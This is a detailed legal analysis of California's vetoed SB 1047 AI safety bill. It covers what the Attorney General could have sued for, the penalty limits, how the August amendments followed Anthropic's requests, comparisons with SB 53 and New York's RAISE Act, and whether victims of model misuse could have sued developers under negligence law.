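Even the 5 June text did not require developers to prove that misuse was impossible. A developer without the exemption could train a model with a hazardous capability if its safeguards were good enough. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties.

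The California Chamber of Commerce made the stronger argument that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed that this put developers in an impossible position and proposed abolishing the exemption. But the exemption was optional, so the Chamber went too far in claiming that the rule prevented companies from training frontier models.

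The committee supported the bill, but it too doubted whether developers could meet one of the requirements. Under the bill, a developer remained responsible for its model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee described this as "guaranteeing the safety" of the model up to that point and wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

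To illustrate the problem, the committee compared two figures for OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million used to train GPT-4. The committee responded by letting a state body change the thresholds starting in 2027. Its amendments still required developers to identify, before training, tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives as well as the original model.

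Developers of open-weight models might therefore have been unable to meet the June wording's requirement for modified copies, although "prove that misuse is impossible" still exaggerated it. The phrase exaggerates the enrolled bill much more. That version required developers to take reasonable care in their testing procedures to evaluate whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, which they could do even if the result was uncertain or unwelcome. If derivatives did pose such a risk, the developer could not release the model.

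### Immature standards and hindsight

Lofgren's objection that standard tests did not yet exist is stronger. Bridge engineers have detailed codes and decades of experience, but a test that caught a danger in one AI model could miss it in the next.

After a disaster, the test that would have revealed the danger would seem obvious. A developer that had run 400 tests might still have faced an expert witness who described the one it had missed. Comparing its practices with those of other developers would have offered limited protection, because only a handful of companies could afford to train covered models and their methods differed.

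On this point, the enrolled bill gave developers less explicit protection than the 5 June text. For the purposes of an exemption, the 5 June text defined a risk as reasonably foreseeable only if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, a government standards body or an organisation that such a body cited. The enrolled bill contained neither the exemption nor the definition. However, the definition did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company might have had to answer for a danger that only a rival knew about.

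Several parts of the enrolled bill would have reduced the risk of a developer being judged in hindsight. Section 22603(i) required developers to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting organisations. A developer that had followed this guidance would have had strong evidence that its choices were reasonable when it made them. The test records and annual audits would have provided more evidence from before the disaster, though they could also have counted against a developer that had ignored an auditor's recommendation.

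Developers only had to "consider" the guidance, and following it did not guarantee protection from a lawsuit. The change from "implement" to "consider" let developers use better methods more freely, but it also gave courts more room to decide that the official methods were not enough. As Lofgren had pointed out, the agencies and the industry had not yet written the guidance.

Critics feared that courts would find fault too easily. Weil feared the opposite, writing that it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to prove a failure if nobody had thought of a better safety method at the time. He was probably right about a wholly new attack, such as the one the hackers used against Alder. A developer would have been at more risk if a researcher had described the attack in an obscure paper a month before release. A court would then have had to decide whether a careful company would have found the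 paper, taken it seriously and delayed the release to test for the attack.

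## What the Attorney General could sue for

If a court found that a developer had been careless, section 22606(a) of the California Legislature's enrolled text let the Attorney General seek civil penalties, injunctive or declaratory relief, monetary damages, punitive damages, attorney's fees and costs, and any other relief the court thought appropriate. Only the civil penalty on developers had a condition about harm, and that condition was far easier to meet than the definition of critical harm.

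### The civil penalty

The Attorney General could seek this penalty for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property. A violation that was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety" also qualified. The clause contained no reference to critical harm, mass casualties or $500 million.

The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for any later one.

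| Cost of training compute | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $30 million |
| $200 million | Up to $20 million | Up to $60 million |
| $1 billion | Up to $100 million | Up to $300 million |

The court would have priced the computing power at average cloud rates at the time of training. A company that trained more cheaply on its own chips could not have used its actual costs to lower the limit. Salaries and the cost of data would not have counted. In June, the California State Assembly had described a broader basis for the limit, the whole cost of developing the model except labour.

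The limit on the penalty depended on the model's training cost, not on the damage, so it could be much smaller than the damage. Birch, the imaginary company that ignored its own test results, had spent $200 million on training, and hackers used its model to do $700 million of damage. The most it could have paid for a first violation was $20 million, less than 3% of the damage. The limit would have been the same if the hackers had done $1 million of damage. The bill set no minimum and did not tell judges how to choose an amount below the limit.

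The bill also left open how to count violations. A single careless release might breach the duty to implement safeguards, the general duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. If a court treated those as three violations, the limit for a $100 million model would be $10 million plus two penalties of $30 million, or $70 million. The developer would argue that a "subsequent" violation has to come later, and these three happened together. The Attorney General could answer that the bill capped total penalties for related violations at $10 million for auditors and operators of computing clusters, but set no such cap for developers.

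The penalty limit was similarly unclear for fine-tuned models. Suppose a company spent $20 million fine-tuning another company's $100 million model and so became the developer of a new covered model. The limit for its first violation would be $2 million if only its own computing counted, or $12 million if the original training counted too. The bill's definition of "developer" treats heavy fine-tuning as a kind of initial training, which supports the smaller figure.

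The penalty applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026. If a company had carelessly released a model in 2025 and a disaster followed in 2027, the company could have argued that its violation came too early to be penalized. The Attorney General would have replied that the company broke the law every day it kept the model available.

### A careless release and $40 million of damage

Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model and releases it even though the company's tests show that it gives precise instructions for attacking power companies. A hacker follows the instructions and attacks a small electricity supplier, destroying $40 million of equipment but hurting nobody.

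The damage is 8% of the $500 million threshold, so this is not a critical harm. But the company probably violated the bill, because when it released the model, there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use it for a much larger attack. The violation harmed property, so the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $10 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, although it is unclear whether those would include the supplier's loss.

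A developer's duties of care concerned the risk of critical harm, but the penalty depended on the harm the violation actually caused. A developer could therefore be liable even if the critical harm it had risked did not fully occur. This is the main weakness in the claim that developers faced liability only after a catastrophe.

The Attorney General could sue only if the developer had broken a duty under the bill. If a company's only mistake had been a weak filter against phishing messages, and fraudsters had used its model to steal $40 million, there would normally have been no violation, because the bill's duty of care covered critical harm, not ordinary fraud.

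In a harder case that combines the two, a company releases a model that gives dangerous help with biological weapons, which makes the release unlawful. Nobody uses it to make a weapon, but fraudsters use it to steal $40 million. Read literally, the clause might allow a penalty, because the unlawful release gave the fraudsters their tool. The company could argue that the fraudsters would have used another model, and that a ban meant to prevent catastrophes should not make it pay for thefts. Courts generally limit negligence liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. A court might have read "causes" the same way, but the bill did not expressly require that.

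This is the closest the enrolled bill came to imposing liability for any misuse. Even here, the company would be at risk only because it had released a model the law barred it from releasing.

Pillsbury's summary gave the two percentages without mentioning harm in the same sentence, while Brookings's summary described the harm condition as stricter than it was.

### Orders before anyone was hurt

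To get an injunction, the Attorney General would have had to show a violation but not harm. If a company began training a covered model without a safety and security protocol, the Attorney General could have sued the next day for an order to stop until it had one. If an audit found that a company was ignoring its protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce it. Neither failure would have led to a civil penalty unless it had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

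Declaratory relief is a court ruling on what the law requires that doesn't order anyone to do anything. Before a company released a heavily fine-tuned model, for example, such a ruling might have settled a dispute over whether it was a covered model.

The California Supreme Court made injunctions easier for public bodies to obtain in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If the law provides for an injunction and the public body will probably win its case, courts presume that the possible harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable damage. A developer facing a long delay to a product that had cost $1 billion would have tried to show such damage.

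The protocols, audit reports, compliance statements and incident reports that the bill required from developers would have helped the Attorney General bring such cases. The June version would have sent much of this material to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would have advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The enrolled bill had no such office, so the Attorney General's staff would have had to evaluate the technical evidence themselves or hire people who could.

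An injunction would have been most useful before a model's release. A court could order a company to take an open-weight model off its website, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The Attorney General would therefore have had a reason to act early against a dangerous open release, while any harm was still only predicted.

The June version expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights. The enrolled bill did not list those orders, but it allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate," which was broad enough to include them in a serious case.

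### Damages and fees

Damages for a large disaster could have cost a developer far more than the penalty. The enrolled bill allowed "monetary damages" but did not specify whose losses they would cover.

Under the narrower reading, the state could have recovered only its own losses, such as the cost of emergency crews and repairs to state property. Under the broader reading, the Attorney General could also have recovered the losses of people and businesses. If $50 million of the $700 million in damage done with Birch's model had fallen on the state, and the maximum penalty were $20 million, Birch would have owed up to $70 million under the narrower reading and up to $720 million under the broader one, before punitive damages and fees.

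The bill's history somewhat supports the broader reading. The June version provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", which clearly included victims. In his May letter, Wiener also described the Attorney General as seeking damages on the public's behalf. The legislature later removed "to persons aggrieved", which can support either side. A developer would argue that this took victims' losses out, while the Attorney General would argue that the shorter phrase included everyone's losses.

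The bill's lack of procedure supports the narrower reading. California's antitrust law expressly lets the Attorney General recover money for residents whom companies have overcharged, and it has rules for notifying those residents and letting them opt out. SB 1047 had no rules for identifying victims, dividing the money or dealing with losses outside California. Section 22606(d) sent penalties to the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund, a state fund for the Attorney General's enforcement work, but the bill did not specify where damages should go.

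Under the broader reading, a developer might also have had to pay twice for the same loss, because the bill left other legal remedies in place. A court would presumably have prevented this by deducting what victims had already received, but the bill did not explain how.

The bill allowed punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, under section 3294(a) of California's Civil Code. That section requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes despicable conduct in which the defendant knowingly disregards other people's safety. An ordinary mistake in testing or a failure to predict a new kind of attack would not qualify.

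Birch would have faced a greater risk of punitive damages, because a jury could have found that its managers knew of the danger from their own tests and ignored it. California courts generally award punitive damages only to plaintiffs who have suffered actual damage, so the uncertainty about whose losses counted would have affected these awards too.

The Attorney General could also have recovered attorney's fees and costs. These would usually have been small next to the other sums, but a case about how an advanced model was tested would have needed expensive expert witnesses. The bill did not let a developer recover its own fees if it won.

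### Wiener's "if and only if"

Wiener claimed in the *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* of 1 July 2024 that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer's failure had led to a catastrophe. The latest version of the bill at that time was dated 20 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

According to the Assembly committee's analysis of 18 June, that version of the bill let the Attorney General seek "preventive relief", including an injunction, if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating it. The analysis says this relief, damages and shutdown orders were available only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. It lists the civil penalty in a separate sentence, without repeating that condition.

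| Remedy | Wiener, 1 July | 20 June version, as the committee described it | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | After a catastrophe | After harm, or when a threat was imminent | No condition of harm |
| Civil penalty | After a catastrophe | Not clear that any harm was needed | After death, bodily harm, or harm to or theft of property, or when a threat was imminent |
| Damages | After a catastrophe | After harm, or when a threat was imminent | No stated condition, but there had to be a loss |

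Wiener's statement was wrong about both versions of the bill. An imminent threat is something that has not yet happened, and neither version limited "harm" to catastrophes.

He may have been thinking only of large claims for money after a disaster. The passage answers the charge that the bill created new liability for start-ups, and he was comparing the bill with tort suits, which usually follow an injury. But "if and only if" excludes the other cases. He was more accurate in writing that a developer had to have failed at something, although he named only some of the duties it could breach.

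According to the committee's analysis, Wiener had agreed to keep working on the enforcement provisions with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, as Foley & Lardner noted, and a new version appeared the next day.

### The August amendments and Anthropic's requests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to Wiener on 23 July 2024 that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. One of its main requests was to greatly narrow enforcement before any harm occurred and focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, because the best precautions were still uncertain. It proposed that, after a catastrophe, a court should consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. It also asked the legislature to drop the Frontier Model Division.

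Anthropic's letter is useful evidence of how developers read the July version. Anthropic expected to have duties under the bill and was willing to support it. It believed that the state could act before a catastrophe, although Wiener had written three weeks earlier that the state could not.

The legislature accepted several of these requests in August. It removed the Frontier Model Division and restricted civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The enrolled bill also made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

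But Anthropic did not get everything it had asked for. The enrolled bill still allowed penalties without a catastrophe, and it allowed injunctions in more cases than the June version, which had limited them to when harm had occurred or a threat was imminent.

On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill had improved substantially and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He added that the company was not certain of this and that some parts still seemed concerning or ambiguous.

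### Contracts and corporate structures

Section 22606(c) limited developers' use of contracts to avoid liability under SB 1047. It voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that required customers to reimburse it for penalties in exchange for access to its products. It also voided terms that waived liability for a violation or made that liability harder to enforce. Both rules covered "contracts of adhesion", standard terms that a customer must accept in full or do without the product.

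This rule mattered for downstream misuse because contracts are one of the main ways companies divide responsibility for it. A developer could still have banned dangerous uses in its terms and cut off customers who broke them, but it could not have made an innocent business that built an app on its model pay for the developer's own violation. The licences of many open-weight models disclaim all liability, and those disclaimers would not have affected liability under the bill.

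The rule covered only liability arising from a violation of SB 1047, so it did not affect terms about copyright claims or late payments. It did not directly address insurance. An insurer takes on risk in exchange for a premium, not for access to a model, so a developer could probably have insured against some damages, though California's public policy does not allow insurance against punitive damages.

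The other way to avoid paying was to make a company with few assets the official developer of a model. For example, a parent company worth $50 billion might create a subsidiary with $1 million in assets for this purpose. If the model caused a disaster, the state could win its case but collect almost nothing.

If related companies took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" when they set up their corporate structure, and that structure hindered penalties, damages or an injunction, the bill required courts to disregard it to the maximum extent the law allowed. The companies would then have been jointly and severally liable, so the state could have collected the full amount from any of them.

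A subsidiary created for ordinary tax or business reasons would not have met the first condition, even if it was short of money. The rule also applied only to affiliated companies, so if an independent start-up developed a model and then went bankrupt, the state could not have used the rule to collect from the start-up's customers or from a company that had only sold it computing power.

### Enforcement under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

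California's current law, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA), sets much lower penalties. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, depending on the violation's severity. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's limit for a first violation would have been 100 times as high.

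SB 53's penalty is easier to trigger in one respect, because it does not require harm or a threat. The Attorney General can seek it if a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes certain false or misleading statements, or breaks its own published safety framework. Under SB 1047, a developer that only failed to publish its protocol would probably have faced an injunction but no penalty.

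The two laws differ most when a developer releases a model carelessly. SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and its enforcement section does not provide for damages. If Birch had released its model under SB 53, the Attorney General would have had to show that the release broke Birch's own framework or that Birch had lied or failed to publish or report something. Birch could have been fined at most $1 million per violation, compared with the $700 million of damage. Victims could still have tried to sue under ordinary tort law.

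SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section applies only to large developers.

New York also reduced the penalties in its RAISE Act. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model. The amended law lowered them to $1 million and $3 million. Only New York's Attorney General can seek these penalties, and cannot do so until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

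## Whether private plaintiffs could have sued

The enrolled bill gave victims of a disaster no right to sue under it. Section 22606(a) authorised the Attorney General to bring a civil action, but no section expressly allowed or forbade lawsuits by victims. A victim would have had to rely on other law, either by using a breach of the bill to support a different claim or by suing for ordinary negligence.

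### Why silence meant no right to sue

The California Supreme Court addressed this kind of silence in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010). Louie Lu, a card dealer, sued his employer over a policy that made dealers share their tips. A section of the Labor Code makes tips the property of the employees for whom customers leave them, but the court held that Lu could not sue under it. A private person can sue for breach of a statute only if the legislature intended to allow it. Courts first look for clear wording, such as a statement that an injured person may sue, and then consider the statute's history if the wording leaves doubt.

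SB 1047 did not expressly give victims a right to sue. It gave enforcement to a public official, much as the statute in *Lu* did. Wiener wrote in a May 2024 letter that the bill did not allow private lawsuits. Courts give a single legislator's letter little weight, but nothing in the enrolled text contradicted his statement.

Unlike SB 1047, California's later law on AI companion chatbots, SB 243, expressly allows private lawsuits. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, people who suffer "an injury in fact" can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

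### The exception for employees

Section 22607(b) let an employee "harmed by a violation of this subdivision" ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. The wording is a mistake, because subdivision (b) imposed no duties. The reference must have been to subdivision (a), which barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who took safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

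If a company fired an engineer for reporting that it had skipped its tests, she could have asked for her job back while the dispute continued. The bill defined "employee" to include contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

The subdivision did not mention damages, but section 22607(f) preserved other protections for employees. One of them, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already lets workers sue for damages if an employer retaliates against them for reporting what they reasonably believed was a breach of the law. SB 1047 also protected employees who reported a dangerous model when the employer had broken no law. Section 1102.5 would not clearly have covered them, so the injunction might have been their most useful remedy. SB 53 went further by giving whistleblowers a private right of action and letting them recover their legal fees, according to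 Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

The legislature wrote a private remedy for employees immediately after the section on the Attorney General's powers, but not for anyone else. That makes it harder to argue that leaving out victims was an oversight.

### Whether earlier versions went further

The bill's 20 March 2024 version contained the strongest hint of a wider right to sue. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it would have required the proposed Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, so the drafters evidently expected such lawsuits.

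But the clause did not give those people a right to sue. They could already bring negligence claims, and juries in those cases would have needed instructions too. The same version authorised only the Attorney General to enforce the bill, and its damages for "persons aggrieved" were part of the Attorney General's action.

By June, the reference to injured individuals was gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the instructions as covering "actions involving violations related to developers of covered models". A plaintiff relying on the March wording would have had to explain why the legislature removed it.

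### Borrowing the bill through the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under the "unlawful" branch, a plaintiff can treat a business's violation of almost any other law as unfair competition, whether or not that law has its own private right of action. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base such a claim on a federal banking statute even though Congress had repealed that statute's private right of action.

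SB 1047 did not close this route. Section 22606(e) provided that "This section does not limit the application of other laws." Section 22608 made the bill's duties cumulative with those under other law and added that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer could have argued that the legislature wanted only the Attorney General to enforce the bill, but would have had to overcome both clauses and *Rose*.

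SB 1047 had no sentence barring private plaintiffs from using it as the basis for suits under other laws. The legislature had included one in the California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018. That act lets people sue over certain data breaches but provides that nothing in it shall "serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law".

The Unfair Competition Law would still have been a poor way to recover losses from a catastrophe. Since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under it only if they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. Someone who was only worried about a careless release could not have sued. Someone with physical injuries would also have needed to show a financial loss, and might have argued that medical bills or lost wages were enough.

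A plaintiff who qualified could have sought an injunction or restitution, but not damages. Restitution is the return of money or property that the defendant took from the plaintiff, or in which the plaintiff has an ownership interest. Suppose the water system attack that used Birch's model had forced a bottling plant to throw away $3 million of stock. The plant would have lost property, but it had never paid Birch anything, so Birch would have had nothing to return.

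The injunction was the more valuable remedy. The plant could have asked a court to stop Birch from offering the model until it had adequate safeguards. A rival AI company might have done the same if it could prove it lost sales because Birch saved money by ignoring the bill. California courts have allowed businesses to sue competitors on this kind of theory.

The same law allows district attorneys and the city attorneys of the state's largest cities to seek injunctions and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They are not private plaintiffs, but their powers qualify the claim that only the Attorney General could sue. Only the Attorney General could have used the remedies in SB 1047 itself, but a San Francisco city attorney could probably have sued under the older statute over a breach of the bill's duties.

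Plaintiffs could also have based claims on developers' published documents. In IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, Lily Li, the founder of Metaverse Law, predicts that consumers could use disclosures under SB 53 as evidence of unfair and deceptive practices. Her reasoning also applies to SB 1047, which would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports. A customer who bought access to a model because of a false safety promise could have sued for a refund.

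### Using a breach to prove negligence

Section 669 of California's Evidence Code offered victims a route to damages. It lets a court presume that a defendant was negligent if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused death or injury to a person or property.
3. The harm came from the kind of event that the law was meant to prevent.
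4. The victim belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

In *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), the California Supreme Court used section 669 to let a negligence claim go ahead against a seller of alcohol, even though his customer had done the immediate harm. The seller, who owned a mountain lodge, had served the customer until after five in the morning, and the customer then drove into the plaintiff's car. State law made it a crime to serve someone who was obviously drunk, but gave injured people no right to sue. The legislature reversed the court's result in 1978 by expressly protecting most sellers of alcohol from such claims.

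Victims of Birch's carelessness could have made a similar argument. A cyberattack that does $700 million of damage is the kind of event SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and the bill's stated concern with public safety suggests that it protected the public at large. But the third condition would have limited the argument by excluding people defrauded with a model whose release was unlawful only because the model could help with biological weapons.

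The presumption would often have added little, because many of the bill's central duties required only reasonable care. To show a breach of one of those duties, a victim would have had to prove carelessness, which the presumption is supposed to make unnecessary. The presumption would have helped more with the duty to follow the safety protocol as written, because a victim could have shown a breach by proving that a company released a model its own protocol barred.

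Violations of other specific duties would have been harder to connect to the damage. A company that hired its auditor late would have broken the law, but the delay would rarely have caused an attack.

Section 669 also does not create a new kind of lawsuit. It helps a plaintiff prove that a defendant was careless, but appellate courts generally require the plaintiff to have a negligence claim already. How much SB 1047 could have helped a victim therefore depends on the strength of ordinary negligence claims against AI developers.

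### What victims could already claim

Victims could already sue for negligence under section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which sets out the general duty of care that Wiener compared with the bill. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. A plaintiff who succeeds can recover damages for medical costs, lost earnings, pain and damaged property.

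The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from the bill's supporters, describes developers as already liable under tort law if they fail to take reasonable care. After the veto, the *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* warned that those who use AI could be liable under tort, contract or other laws if it causes harm, particularly if they use it negligently.

Under that general rule, a victim of misuse would not necessarily win against a developer. A court would first have to decide whether the developer owed the victim a duty, and California decisions support both answers.

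A victim of AI misuse could cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) to support a claim against the developer. A radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, killing that driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest created a foreseeable risk that listeners would drive recklessly. The victim could argue that releasing a dangerous model likewise invites other people to do harm.

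A developer would prefer to rely on *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using FaceTime crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her family argued that Apple should have designed FaceTime to block its use while driving. A California appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty and that its design was not the legal cause of the crash. A claim against an AI developer might be stronger, because tests before release can show that a particular model gives working plans for an attack.

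Courts can also refuse to recognise a duty because of its wider consequences. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that employers could foresee workers taking Covid home, but held that they owed no duty to the workers' families. The court feared an enormous number of lawsuits and the burden on essential businesses. A developer whose model had contributed to an epidemic would probably cite that decision.

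Existing law could have gone further than SB 1047 if courts had accepted Weil's comparison with blasting and imposed strict liability. He acknowledged that courts might be reluctant to treat any kind of software development as abnormally dangerous.

### Andreessen Horowitz and purely economic loss

Andreessen Horowitz argued in its August letter that contracts already limited many tort claims against developers. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), quoting the decision for the rule that negligence law often bars claims for "pure economic loss in deference to a contract".

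In *Sheen*, a homeowner who lost his house in a foreclosure sale accused his bank of carelessly handling his requests to change the terms of his loans. The California Supreme Court rejected his negligence claim because his losses arose from his contracts with the bank and were purely economic, meaning financial harm without personal injury or property damage. This rule stops people from using negligence law to rewrite contracts they made.

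Andreessen Horowitz was right about many disputes between developers and customers. If a company loses $5 million in sales because of a model's bad advice, its contract with the developer will normally decide who bears the loss. But most victims of the disasters in SB 1047 would not have been parties to the developer's contract with the user. If a terrorist who had accepted the developer's terms of service used the model to kill people, *Sheen* would not bar claims for their deaths.

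The economic loss rule can apply even to plaintiffs who have no contract with the defendant, when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost income after a gas leak drove thousands of residents from a Los Angeles suburb. The businesses had no contract with the gas company concerning the leak, but the California Supreme Court still rejected their negligence claims for lost income.

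| Loss | Does the economic loss rule bar a negligence claim? |
|---|---|
| A stranger dies or suffers an injury | No |
| An attack destroys a stranger's equipment | No |
| A stranger loses sales but suffers no physical damage | Usually |
| A customer loses sales because a model performs badly | Usually |
| An attack erases a stranger's computer files | Unsettled, because courts may disagree about whether data is property |

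The rule matters most for cyberattacks. Suppose $300 million of the damage done with Birch's model was to pumps and pipes, and the other $400 million was income lost by businesses that had no water but suffered no physical damage. The owners of the pumps and pipes could have sued Birch in negligence for their $300 million, but the other businesses would usually have recovered nothing. SB 1047 let the Attorney General seek "monetary damages" without mentioning this rule, so the firm had a reasonable argument that the bill could expand liability for financial losses, but a much weaker one about deaths, injuries and physical destruction.

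The bill might also have weakened the contracts Andreessen Horowitz relied on. Section 22606(c) voided terms that waived "a liability arising from a violation of this chapter", without limiting this to liability owed to the state. A customer whose negligence claim rested on a breach of the bill could have argued that a waiver in the developer's terms was void. The developer could have replied that the clause belonged to a section about the Attorney General's lawsuits.

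### How much would have changed for a victim

A victim could not have sued under SB 1047 itself, but could have sued for negligence whether or not the bill passed. The bill would not have taken away any existing claim.

The largest practical change would probably have been in the evidence available to plaintiffs. thezvi considered transparency the bill's main addition to current law. Developers would have had to keep their detailed test records until five years after the model was no longer available. California normally gives people two years to sue over an injury and three over damaged property, so the records would usually have outlasted those deadlines. The bill exempted unredacted protocols and audit reports from public records requests but did not stop a court from ordering a developer to give them to a plaintiff.

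A successful case by the Attorney General could have helped victims. California courts can prevent a defendant from disputing an issue that it has fought and lost, even when the new plaintiff took no part in the first case. If the state had proved that Birch released its model carelessly, victims might not have had to prove it themselves. A loss by the state would not have bound victims, so they could still have tried to prove it in their own cases.

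The bill might also have affected whether a court found that a developer owed a duty of care. Even if a court doubted that software companies should answer for their users' crimes, the bill would have required some of them to guard against those crimes. That could have been enough to distinguish a case like *Modisette*. It would have mattered most to people whose claims were already plausible, such as the families of anyone killed with Birch's model. Victims of the attack using Alder's model would have gained very little, because Alder had taken reasonable care.
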